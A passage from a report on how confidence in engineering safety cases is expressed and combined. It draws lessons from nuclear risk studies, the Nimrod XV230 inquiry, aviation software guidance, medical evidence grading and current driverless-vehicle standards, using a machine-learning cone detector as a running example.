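The simplest of the four approaches uses only three labels. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, call a claim true or false only if there is strong knowledge behind that verdict, and otherwise call it uncertain. Knowledge is strong if it meets all four of these criteria:

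- *Direction*: the evidence consistently points one way, is large and representative enough to be reliable, and includes the results of an active search for counter-evidence.
- *Interpretation*: the meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial, and somebody has looked for biases and unstated assumptions.
- *Source*: the people who supplied the evidence are trusted and have no conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified it.
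- *Method*: the methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved a new method.

If the knowledge is weak, the team can still treat a claim as an assumption when there is a reliable way to enforce it, or to detect that it has stopped being true and respond.

The labels then pass up the argument. If the justification for a step is true, the claim takes the label that its subclaims give it. If the justification is false or uncertain, the claim is uncertain regardless of its subclaims' labels. This is less harsh than multiplying by confidence in a sideclaim.

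The worked example is a machine learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. Its developers want to claim that it finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. In a test, the tool matches experts who look at the same photographs, and the knowledge behind this result is strong. But experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs, and nobody has established whether they do, so the top claim is uncertain despite the good test. A report that gave only the tool's hit rate would not reveal this problem.

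Cone detection on dry nights is labelled uncertain after the first test, because two roads are not representative. If the detector had found only 80% of cones on 20 varied roads, and an independent team had verified the result, the claim that it meets the 95% threshold would be labelled false. The labels therefore distinguish missing evidence from counter-evidence. "The function does not run in rain" can be labelled an assumption, provided that the switch linked to the wipers is reliable. A carmaker testing its own detector has an obvious conflict of interest, which is relevant to the source criterion but is not included in any of the combination formulas.

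Hafver and colleagues say that any uncertain item makes the top claim uncertain, and that nobody should accept such an argument. The first statement is too strong under the usual rules of three-valued logic. If either of two subclaims is enough and one is true, the claim is true even when the other is uncertain. Where every subclaim is necessary, though, one uncertain item is enough to prevent acceptance, and many cases for learned components would stay uncertain for a long time. The label also doesn't show progress. A claim could be uncertain after testing on two roads and still uncertain after nine, until someone decides that ten are representative enough. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

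### Different readings of the same word

A common objection to reporting in words is that people understand them differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which failed partly because decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. But numbers can also mislead. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had serious doubts about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of the uncertainty.

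One remedy is to define the words. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest representative values of 0.99 for "very confident", 0.9 for "confident" and 0.5 for "neutral". Readers then know that "confident" leaves ten times as much doubt as "very confident", but the assessor must again supply probabilities. *Certus* (2025), which introduces the confidence language that Diemert later tested, instead represents each judgement as a fuzzy set, so that a word covers a range of values without sharp boundaries. This is closer to how people use words, but two assessors can still choose different words for the same evidence.

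Stating the facts behind a confidence grade is more useful than giving the grade itself. One reader may take "moderate confidence" as permission to proceed and another as a warning, but "two roads, both dry, 300 cones" leaves little room for misunderstanding.

### Averages made of words

Replacing numbers with grades doesn't prevent averaging. If four of the cone detector's subclaims are "high" and the field record is "low", a manager can easily summarise the case as "mostly high" or colour it green. Either summary hides the contradicted field record, just as an average of 0.78 does.

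The three-valued labels avoid this, because a necessary subclaim that is false or uncertain always prevents the top claim from being true. An unresolved defeater does the same in Assurance 2.0. Certus calculates an overall grade, but first checks that the user's rules treat defeaters properly, for instance that a defeater lowers confidence in the claim it attacks. Confidence arguments and lists of defeaters have no such protection when someone summarises them in a word.

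### Weighing cost against risk

Words are least helpful when a team has to choose between two ways of spending money. Suppose the cone detector's team can afford either tests on more night roads or a fresh check of the labels, and the report describes the doubts about roads and labels as "moderate". Even rough guesses at the probabilities would help the team choose. If there is a 20% chance that the detector is inadequate on other roads and a 5% chance of a serious flaw in the labels, and both would do similar harm, the road tests are the better choice unless they cost more than four times as much as the label check. If the costs were equal, the road tests would still be the better choice with guesses of 10% and 8%.

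Bloomfield and Rushby accept this objection. A cheaper, less thorough set of tests may still leave an argument sound, but assessors should be less confident in it, and a verdict of "sound" doesn't show the difference. They therefore use probabilities to compare arguments, but warn that the absolute values mean little. Hawkins and colleagues have experts judge, without numbers, how likely each deficit is to make a step in the argument false and how much damage that would do, and then match the effort spent on each deficit to its risk. This works well when one deficit is plainly worse than another, but poorly when the experts think two are about equal.

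A number can also go inside the claim, as Goodenough and colleagues and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend when a claim needs to be quantified. The cone detector's claim would become "recall is at least 95% on dry nights", with counts to support it and a list of doubts about those counts. The team would still need its rough guesses to decide whether to pay for the roads or the labels, even if it left those guesses out of the report.

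## How do other safety-critical fields report confidence?

Nuclear engineers, air forces, aircraft makers and medical researchers were choosing between numbers, grades and lists of doubts to report confidence long before anyone had to assess machine learning components. They summarise large bodies of evidence for people who will read little else, and some of their summaries went badly wrong.

| Field | What goes into the summary | What should stand beside it now | What went wrong |
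|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Failure rates of equipment and people, combined into the probability of a reactor accident | The uncertainty from inputs, from models and from omissions | A 1975 study understated its uncertainty, and many people read only its summary |
| Military aviation | Judgements about separate hazards, combined into a claim that the aircraft is safe | An explicit argument, its evidence and the conditions of use | A safety case presented the Nimrod as safe although its makers had left many hazards open |
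| Civil aviation software | Nothing, because developers must meet every objective | Evidence for each objective | The guideline never explains why its objectives are enough, so it is hard to extend to new technology |
| Medicine | Judgements about the studies, combined into a grade for the evidence | The reason for every reduction in the grade | Different quality scales led to opposite conclusions about the same trials |

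### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957, an American study estimated how much harm a large reactor accident could do. It gave no probability, because experts didn't think anyone could calculate one. In the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, attempted to calculate both the harm and the probability.

The study relied on two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one event, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its possible causes. Suppose water flows through two open valves in parallel, so the flow stops only if both close. If each valve closes by mistake once in 100 demands, and they fail independently, the flow stops once in 10,000 demands. This is the same multiplication as in the product of doubts, and it is invalid for the same reason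 if one fire can disable both valves.

Nobody could check the final probability against experience, because no commercial reactor had suffered a core melt. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years. The formula for tests without failures then gives a rate below about one melt in 100 reactor-years at 95% confidence. Any stronger claim had to rely on data on individual parts, simplified models and engineering judgement.

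The NRC asked a seven-member committee, which included earlier critics and defenders of the study, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. But they could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. Some of its assumptions were too pessimistic, such as giving no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, while others were too optimistic, such as its treatment of failures with a common cause.

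They were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated", although they couldn't say by how much. The reasons included sparse data, poor statistics and uncertainties that the study had not carried consistently through the calculation.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compares these findings with earlier reviews for EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry. It concludes that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. So the reviewers disagreed about whether the direction of the error could be known, but agreed that the study had overstated its precision.

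### A summary that people misused

The study's executive summary did more harm than its statistics. Lewis and colleagues found that the public and policymakers read this summary far more widely than any other part. It understated the uncertainty and did not show the full consequences of an accident, and some people used the study to argue that reactor risks were acceptable.

Readers had little chance of checking the summary. The committee called the main report "inscrutable" because it was very hard to follow any one calculation from beginning to end. According to an NRC summary of the committee's findings, the study's staff had also ignored or evaded some cogent criticism. The committee described some of the NRC's own staff as defensive at best and as having a "siege mentality" at worst. Staff may find it hard to treat objections as useful information once their organisation has published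 a reassuring number.

The NRC then withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the NRC as saying it no longer regarded the study's numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable.

The study's comparisons between accidents proved more reliable. They showed that disturbances during normal operation, small coolant leaks and human errors contributed a lot to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research priorities didn't reflect this. Six months after their report, all three played a part in the Three Mile Island accident. The study had also identified a check valve problem as the largest contributor to the risk of core melts in one type of reactor, and engineers had already dealt with it in the affected plants.

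As in the cyberattack case, the ranking was more reliable than the final probability. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommended generally avoiding absolute probabilities unless there were enough data and analysts could quantify the uncertainty. In other cases, they said, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge without pressure to put a number on them. Frank von Hippel, a committee member, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show.

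### Parameters, models and omissions

Current American guidance addresses much of this criticism by separating the sources of doubt. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) revised the NRC's 2009 guidance and was still the latest version in August 2026. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the modern form of the 1975 calculation. It usually gives the yearly frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material.

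The guidance divides epistemic uncertainty into three types:

- *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the numbers that go into the model, such as how often a pump fails.
- *Model uncertainty* arises when experts could reasonably represent something in several ways and have not agreed on one. An example is how the seals of a coolant pump behave after they lose cooling.
- *Completeness uncertainty* comes from risks that are missing from the model.

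Analysts represent parameter uncertainty by giving each input a probability distribution. They carry the distributions through the calculation and usually compare the mean of the result with a guideline. This requires care when two inputs rest on the same data. Suppose a car has two cameras running the same cone detector, and the driving function fails only if both miss a cone. Engineers think the detector's miss rate is either 1% or 9%, with equal probability, so the mean is 5%. Multiplying 5% by 5% gives a failure rate of 0.25%. But the same miss rate applies to both cameras, so even if their misses are otherwise independent, the failure rate is either 0.01% or 0.81%, with a mean of 0.41%. Multiplying the means would therefore understate the failure rate by more than a third.

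Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. It resembles the problem of three test results that share one set of labels, but here the shared item is an uncertain number.

### Would another assumption change the decision?

Model uncertainty rarely has a natural probability distribution. Under the guidance, analysts should know which part of the model each source of this uncertainty affects, what they assumed, how the assumption affects the result, and whether it errs on the cautious side. They then treat a source as "key" if a credible alternative to the assumption could change the decision.

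Suppose the company requires at least 90% confidence that the cone detector's recall is at least 95%. The original calculation gives 93% confidence, which meets the requirement.

| Assumption in the calculation | Alternative | Confidence | Does it still pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uniform prior | The Jeffreys prior | Within about half a point of 93% | Yes |
| Every cone is independent evidence | Four neighbouring cones count as one | 74% | No |
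| All the labels are correct | 1% are wrong, and each hides a miss | 18% | No |

The company can use this table to see which assumptions affect the decision, even if it doesn't know which alternative is true. It could not have learned this from the 93% alone. The choice of prior doesn't affect the decision, but the other two assumptions do, so the company should find out how clustered the misses are and check the labels.

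Analysts can also give each alternative a weight and average the results, but Drouin and colleagues say this is unusual. Equal weights on independent cones and clusters of four would give a confidence of about 83%. That figure would not show that the decision depends on which alternative is right.

Analysts may adopt a model that the profession has agreed on and largely set aside the alternatives. The model must have a published basis, peer review and wide use, and the NRC must have used or accepted it for that kind of application. This saves a lot of work, but a whole profession can be wrong, as physicists were about physical constants. Engineers who test learned components have few agreed models to adopt.

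### What the model leaves out

Completeness is the hardest of the three to report, because some omissions are unknown. Lewis and colleagues had already written that no event tree or fault tree can be mathematically complete, and that analysts can only try to show with reasonable assurance that any omissions contribute little to the risk.

Drouin and colleagues say analysts can handle a known omission either by extending the model or by using a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing part doesn't matter. Kläs and colleagues made such a calculation when they assumed that a component always fails outside its operating domain. A pessimistic calculation can also show that an omission matters a great deal, as it did for the cone detector.

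No one can honestly assign a probability to unknown omissions, and the guidance doesn't require one. Protection against them has to come from other measures, such as safety margins and monitoring.

Drouin and colleagues also mention known risks that analysts typically leave out, partly because nobody has agreed on how to model them. Two of their examples are ageing equipment and organisational behaviour. Both contributed to the loss of the Nimrod.

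### The Nimrod's open hazards

On 2 September 2006, the reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and run back along the fuselage to a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not prevented this.

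The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. At the handover in 2004, BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's executive summary, which is reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

At least 40% but somewhat less than 70% of the hazards had one or both of these labels. Adding the two groups to get 70% unfinished would count some hazards twice, including H73, the one that probably destroyed the aircraft.

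BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards were in this state, and its staff gave the impression that the work was complete. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that QinetiQ signed off during a slide presentation.

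The ministry's project team then worked through the outstanding hazards and changed H73 from "Open" to "Tolerable", which the inquiry says it plainly was not. "Open" had been accurate, and replacing it made the record look more complete and gave readers less reason to ask about the hot pipe.

### Facts that a mechanic could have corrected

The safety case also contained plain factual errors. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* goes through several of them:

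- The case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire started. There was none.
- It stated that the pipe was in use only while the engines were starting. In fact, crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning.
- It described the pipe as insulated, but the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. Service records showed about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

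The last error is easy to check. If the rate was meant for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours a year, or about 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. If it was meant for each coupling, the discrepancy is smaller because an aircraft has many couplings. Even so, the Authority judges the figure far too optimistic.

People who flew or repaired the aircraft would probably have noticed most of these mistakes, but few of them knew that the safety case existed. The people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. According to the Authority's account, both the overflow valve and the hot pipe were working as designed during the accident. Each part could have passed its own tests without anyone discovering the danger of putting them so close together.

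Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended bringing them in-house, making them shorter and giving front-line crews a major part in writing them. Following advice from the University of York, he also wanted them to argue that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and to indicate where work remained. He proposed the name "risk case" for this reason, but the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205 Issue 8*, the current British rule, still calls it a safety case and ties it to a clearly defined context.

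He is also wary of diagrams. In his speech, he repeats an example from Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers. It is a diagram containing the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with a reference to the hazard log, where the position is much less simple. A confidence figure can mislead in the same way, and an average would have hidden H73 among the other hazards.

Even "40% open" shows only that the work is unfinished. To judge the danger, a reader needs to know which hazards are open, because a percentage counts them all equally. Haddon-Cave criticises safety cases for a similar fault, giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Twenty open hazards about cabin lighting might matter less than one about fuel near a hot pipe.

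### Civil aviation software has no overall score

Developers of commercial aircraft software follow DO-178C, which sets up to 71 objectives depending on how serious a failure would be. They must satisfy every objective that applies, but they don't calculate how confident they are in the software. Some objectives require an independent check by someone other than the person who did the work. Meeting one objective convincingly doesn't make up for failing another, so developers can't do extra testing in place of a required review.

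Rushby works out the unstated reasoning behind the guideline's review of high-level software requirements. Two of the review's objectives make up the main argument. The software requirements must correctly include everything the aircraft system needs, and they must contain nothing it doesn't need. Five other objectives seem to have a different purpose, which Rushby suggests is to increase confidence in the check of the first two. For example, the requirements must be verifiable. A verifiable requirement can still be wrong, but reviewers are more likely to notice the mistake.

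DO-178C owes much of its authority to its record. In 2015, Rushby wrote that investigators had not traced any serious airliner incident to faulty software. They had traced some to faulty requirements, which the guideline doesn't cover. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 also involved faulty requirements, because the flight-control software did what its requirements specified. Meeting every objective is therefore good evidence that the software matches its requirements, but it doesn't establish that the requirements are safe.

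The record supports the practice of experienced companies following the whole guideline, but it doesn't show which of the 71 objectives make that practice effective. Developers may propose a different method if they can explain why it achieves the same result. Rushby points out that this is difficult because the guideline contains no explanation of why its own methods achieve that result.

That becomes a serious problem with machine learning because the cone detector has no complete specification and a reviewer can't easily confirm that the network contains nothing unnecessary. It may, for example, have learned to react to orange bins or the colour of wet tarmac.

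The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began jointly writing a development standard for machine learning components in aviation in 2019. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, extended it in 2024 and opened a consultation on proposed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. These rules are too new to have a safety record like the one that supports DO-178C.

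### Twenty-five ways to score a trial

The clearest example of what a summary score can do probably comes from medicine. Researchers often combine several clinical trials in a meta-analysis to estimate a treatment's effect. Because some trials are better conducted than others, reviewers used to give each one a quality score and place more trust in those that scored well.

In 1999, Peter Jüni and colleagues tested this practice on 17 trials that compared two kinds of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery. They scored every trial on 25 published quality scales and used each scale to separate the better trials from the worse.

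| Number of scales | Result in the better trials | Result in the worse trials |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No clear advantage for the newer drug | The newer drug works better |
| 7 | The newer drug works better | No clear advantage for the newer drug |
| 12 | Similar to the worse trials | Similar to the better trials |

The patients and their outcomes were the same, but a reviewer who relied only on the trials rated better could have reached either conclusion, depending on which scale they used.

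The total scores had no significant relationship with the size of the effect, but one individual item did. Trials reported a larger benefit, on average, when the people who assessed the outcomes knew which drug each patient had received. Combining this item with many others in a total score obscured that relationship. The finding comes from a single set of trials, and the item may not matter as much elsewhere, which is another reason to keep the items separate.

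### The worst domain and the reasons for a grade

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, advises its authors not to rate trials with summary scores. A score needs a weight for every item, and those weights are hard to justify. It may also combine how well researchers conducted a trial with how fully they described it. And two trials can get the same total for different reasons.

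Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials asks instead about five possible sources of bias:

- how researchers assigned patients to treatments
- whether patients received the treatment they were assigned
- missing results
- how researchers measured the outcome
- whether they chose which results to report

Reviewers rate each of these as low risk, some concerns or high risk, and record their reasons. The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst of the five, so perfect random assignment can't compensate for a high risk of bias in the outcome measurement. Several ratings of "some concerns" can also add up to high risk overall, which wouldn't happen if reviewers simply took the worst rating.

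GRADE, a system that many medical organisations use, rates the certainty of the whole body of evidence on a question, rather than of individual trials, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers may lower the grade because of bias in the trials, inconsistent results, too few data, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, or indirectness, which means that the trials studied different patients, treatments or outcomes from those the question asks about.

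The grade appears in a table next to the estimated effect, with notes explaining each reduction. If the grade is "low" because the trials were small and included nobody over 65, a doctor with a 40-year-old patient can decide that the second reason doesn't apply. The doctor couldn't do this with a score of 0.5, which doesn't include the reasons. Core GRADE, a 2025 series of guidance papers in the *BMJ*, keeps a simplified form of this approach and devotes one paper to these tables.

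GRADE still depends on judgement. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a problem is serious enough to lower the rating, and each of the four ratings covers a good deal of variation. The published reasons for a rating don't remove such disagreements, but they let readers see what they are about.

### What carries over to the cone detector?

Indirectness is perhaps the closest match to the cone detector's problems. Testing a drug on younger patients and prescribing it to older ones is much like testing a detector on two well-lit roads and using it on dark ones. An assessor using a GRADE-style rating could report "low" for the subclaim about night and rain after the first tests, lowering the rating once because engineers drove only two roads at night and again because they tested rain only in simulation. The worst-domain rule also suits the five subclaims, since the top claim needs all of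 them, but it would be wrong for convergent support.

Medical reviewers, though, can compare hundreds of trials to learn which flaws tend to exaggerate a benefit, as Jüni and colleagues did on a small scale. Engineers know much less about which flaws in a set of road images exaggerate recall most, so they would rely more on opinion when deciding whether to lower a grade. A drug's molecule also stays the same after approval, whereas a carmaker may retrain its detector every few months, and each time someone has to decide which of the old evidence still applies.

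The nuclear methods depend even more on operating history. Analysts estimate how often a valve fails from the records of many similar valves, and Drouin and colleagues warn that even these data are scarce. A newly trained detector has no comparable set of records. Drouin and colleagues also caution that some of their numerical criteria come from experience with existing reactors and may not suit new designs. A new detector is more like a new design than an existing reactor.

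Lewis and colleagues noticed another limitation of fault trees in ordinary equipment, which is that they treat a valve as either open or closed when a real one may leak. Detection is seldom all or nothing either. If the detector finds a cone two seconds late, the test may count it as found even though the car has already had to brake hard.

The committee did think subjective probabilities could be accurate in some circumstances, such as horse racing. Over many races, the final odds match the results very closely, because experienced people set them and soon find out whether they were right. Assessors of cone detectors could get similar practice by predicting the recall in next month's tests and comparing their predictions with the results, though this wouldn't help them assess the top claim.

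Civil aviation does not allow developers to trade one objective against another. This rule is easy to copy for tasks that are either done or not done, such as having a second team check the labels, but it is harder to know whether the list of tasks is long enough. For aircraft software, decades of flying suggest that it is. Commercial aviation also operates in what the Military Aviation Authority calls a stable and well-understood context, which allows manufacturers, maintenance companies and airlines to write separate safety arguments that fit together. Road vehicles operate in a less stable context, since a construction zone can change overnight and the contractor who changes it has no part in the safety case.

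A team can list its open hazards without a failure history or a complete specification. BAE already had its list when it handed over the Nimrod work, and its customer could have seen that H73 was open without calculating anything. The cone detector's team could write one on the first day of the project, provided that nobody may change a hazard from "open" to "tolerable" without recording what they have learned since.

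## How high must confidence be, and what do standards and regulators ask for?

The cone detector's team can see from a list of open hazards what work remains, but someone still has to decide when the team has done enough. Making that decision from a confidence figure requires a rule for how much confidence is enough.

Suppose assessors are 80% confident in the safety case, and the company accepts at most one serious accident per million hours of driving. If the case is right, the accident rate is 0.1 per million hours. The table lists three uses of the same detector, with an invented accident rate for each if the case is wrong.

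| What the detector does | Accidents per million hours if the case is wrong | Overall rate | Is 80% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights a dashboard warning | 1 | 0.28 | Amply |
| Slows the car while the driver watches | 4.6 | 1.0 | Just |
| Steers the car with nobody watching | 100 | 20 | No |

For the third use, the company would need about 99.1% confidence to stay within its limit.

### From confidence to risk

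The overall rates come from a formula that Bloomfield and Rushby take from a 2018 publication of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A safety case is either right or wrong. Let P be the confidence that it is right, and let R(right) and R(wrong) be the accident rates in the two situations. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is

R = P × R(right) + (1 − P) × R(wrong).

Applying the same law to 90% confidence in a 5% miss rate gave an upper bound of 14.5%. That calculation assumed that failure was certain if the claim was false, whereas here the assessor estimates the failure rate in that case.

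Suppose the claim in a safety case is one serious accident per 10 million hours, the assessors are 99% confident in it, and the rate would be one per 10,000 hours if they are wrong. The 99% chance that they are right contributes 0.99 accidents per 10 million hours to the expected rate, and the 1% chance that they are wrong contributes one per million hours. The total is about 1.1 accidents per million hours, eleven times the claimed rate.

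Almost all of this risk comes from the 1% doubt, so claiming a lower rate barely reduces it. If engineers improved the claimed rate tenfold, to one in 100 million, and confidence stayed at 99%, the overall risk would fall by only 8%.

Reducing the doubt helps much more. Suppose the assessors have confidence P that the safety case is right, and the system is k times as dangerous if the case is wrong. The overall risk is then 1 + (1 − P)(k − 1) times the claimed rate. To keep it to twice the claimed rate, the doubt, 1 − P, can be at most 1 / (k − 1). In the example k is 1,000, so the assessors need about 99.9% confidence.

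| How much more dangerous a wrong case is | Confidence needed to stay within twice the claimed rate |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 88.9% |
| 100 times | 99.0% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |
| 10,000 times | 99.99% |

The overall risk is also an average of two very different outcomes. At 99% confidence, the formula predicts eleven accidents over 10 million hours of driving, which is the average of a 99% chance that the expected number is one and a 1% chance that it is 1,000. A company that would notice the higher accident rate early and switch the function off faces less risk than the formula predicts.

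### How dangerous is a wrong case?

R(wrong) is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate. Engineers write a safety case to describe a system that works as intended, and few study how the system would behave if their argument were false. "Wrong" also covers everything from a recall of 94.9% instead of 95% to a detector that can't detect cones in rain.

The formula uses the average accident rate over all these possibilities, and the rare, severe ones can dominate it. Suppose that a wrong case means double the claimed accident rate nine times out of ten, but an accident every 1,000 hours one time in ten. The average is then about one accident in 10,000 hours, as in the example. An assessor who considered only the typical mistake would calculate an overall risk 1% above the claimed rate, when it is actually eleven times the claimed rate.

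Operating experience can put a limit on the answer without a guess at R(wrong). Bloomfield and Rushby mention that assessors can combine confidence with an absence of failures in testing or early deployment to get a worst-case estimate. The reasoning is roughly that if the case is wrong and the system's accident rate is very high, accidents would probably have happened already, while if the rate is very low, being wrong does little harm. The worst rate lies in between, at about one accident per n hours, where n is the number of accident-free hours so far. At that rate, the possibility of a wrong case adds about (1 − P) / (2.7 × n) to the risk.

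With 99% confidence and 10,000 accident-free hours, the overall risk is therefore at most about 4.7 in 10 million, however dangerous the system would be if the case were wrong. About 37,000 accident-free hours would lower that limit to twice the claimed rate. A trial of 200 cars, each driven an hour a day for six months, would provide almost that many hours.

This bound assumes that the accident rate stays constant and that later driving resembles the trial, which it wouldn't if the trial ended before winter. The people who share the road with the first 200 cars bear the original risk, so the company needs another reason to think starting the trial is acceptable.

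### Integrity levels set the effort

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades safety requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For a function in continuous use, SIL 2 corresponds to between one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours. SIL 1 allows up to ten times as many.

Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware that wears out, but they can rarely demonstrate them for failures caused by mistakes in design or software. For these failures, the standard recommends development and testing methods that become more demanding at each level. SIL 2 therefore describes a target and the methods recommended for reaching it, but not how likely the target is to have been met. In the earlier example, the claimed rate falls within SIL 2, but the overall risk at 99% confidence would fall within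 SIL 1.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles with levels from A to D, called ASILs, where D is the strictest. Engineers choose the level by rating how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and how easily people could avoid that harm. Suppose a software fault makes the car fail to respond to a lane closure. The fault could kill a road worker, the car meets construction zones fairly often, and an attentive driver can usually steer away. Plausible ratings give ASIL B. If nobody is watching the road, the harm is much harder to avoid and the level rises to C.

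A higher ASIL requires more thorough tests and more independent reviews. Two teams can complete all the work for ASIL B and still deserve very different confidence, for instance if only one understood the hazards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a cone detector can run exactly as built and still miss cones. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that problem. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* calls both standards insufficient for higher levels of automation and recommends adding others that include a safety case.

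Bloomfield and Rushby already use probabilities to compare arguments, and they suggest that a rough probability could also help a team justify how much evidence it leaves out at a lower level.

### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Its definition, quoted in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument from evidence, tied to one use and one setting. None of those three adjectives has a defined threshold. The standard defines "acceptable" by reference to the overall risk determined in the safety case, so developers must justify their own threshold and show that they meet it.

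Counter-evidence enters partly through breaches of safety performance indicators. Several parts of UL 4600 also suggest that developers state the limitations of their argument.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is more relevant to the cone detector because it deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on training data, the weaknesses of learned components, and the assurance argument for those components.

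### The new driving regulations

Safety cases are becoming a legal requirement for self-driving cars. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The regulations consist of two parallel texts because some countries approve vehicle types before sale, while others, such as the United States, let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

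Both texts require manufacturers to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers do this with a safety management system and a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, which the authority can review. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of one of the drafts, adds that authorities may demand audits or further tests. The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

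The comparison with a careful driver sets a standard for the car but not for how confident anyone must be that the car meets it. A manufacturer that is 60% confident and one that is 99% confident can make the same claim, and the authority has to judge which of them has enough evidence.

Britain's Statement of Safety Principles for authorising and monitoring automated vehicles is still a draft, on which the government consulted in 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists the draft's themes, including obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards, adapting to weather and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK, which represents transport technology companies, supports the draft but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements to go with it. This suggests that a company couldn't tell from the principles alone how much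 evidence is enough.

China has gone further towards fixed tests. It published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* notes that it replaces a voluntary one from 2024. The new standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and cars that don't need a person to take over within their operating domain (Level 4). Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests. IGARR's *China* (2026), written before the final version, lists a safety case assessment as well as vehicle tests.

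In Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, describes what regulators now expect from a safety case. A company has to explain why the system is safe in its operating domain, what arguments and data support that claim, what premises it rests on, and what residual risk remains. A company could explain all of this without calculating its confidence.

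The Chinese standard also limits the harm from some failures. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, if the user of a Level 3 car does not respond to a takeover request, the car must try to stop safely at the roadside, or at least in its lane. This lowers R(wrong) in the formula, but only when the car detects that the user needs to take over. A detector that has missed a row of cones may not indicate any problem.

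None of these standards and regulations appears to require a minimum confidence in the safety case. The closest thing to a numerical threshold is in the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, which require documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An annex suggests one death in 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The criterion limits the risk without specifying how confident the manufacturer must be that the risk is that low. The calculation with 99% confidence shows how much difference the required level of confidence can make.

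The UN, British and Chinese rules apply to cars that drive themselves, so they would not cover the cone detector in its present role, which is only to assist a driver. They would matter if the carmaker later let the car steer itself through roadworks. A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained model in a regulated safety system as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment, so if the company then retrained the detector, it couldn't simply carry over its old confidence figure.

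### How Waymo judges its safety case

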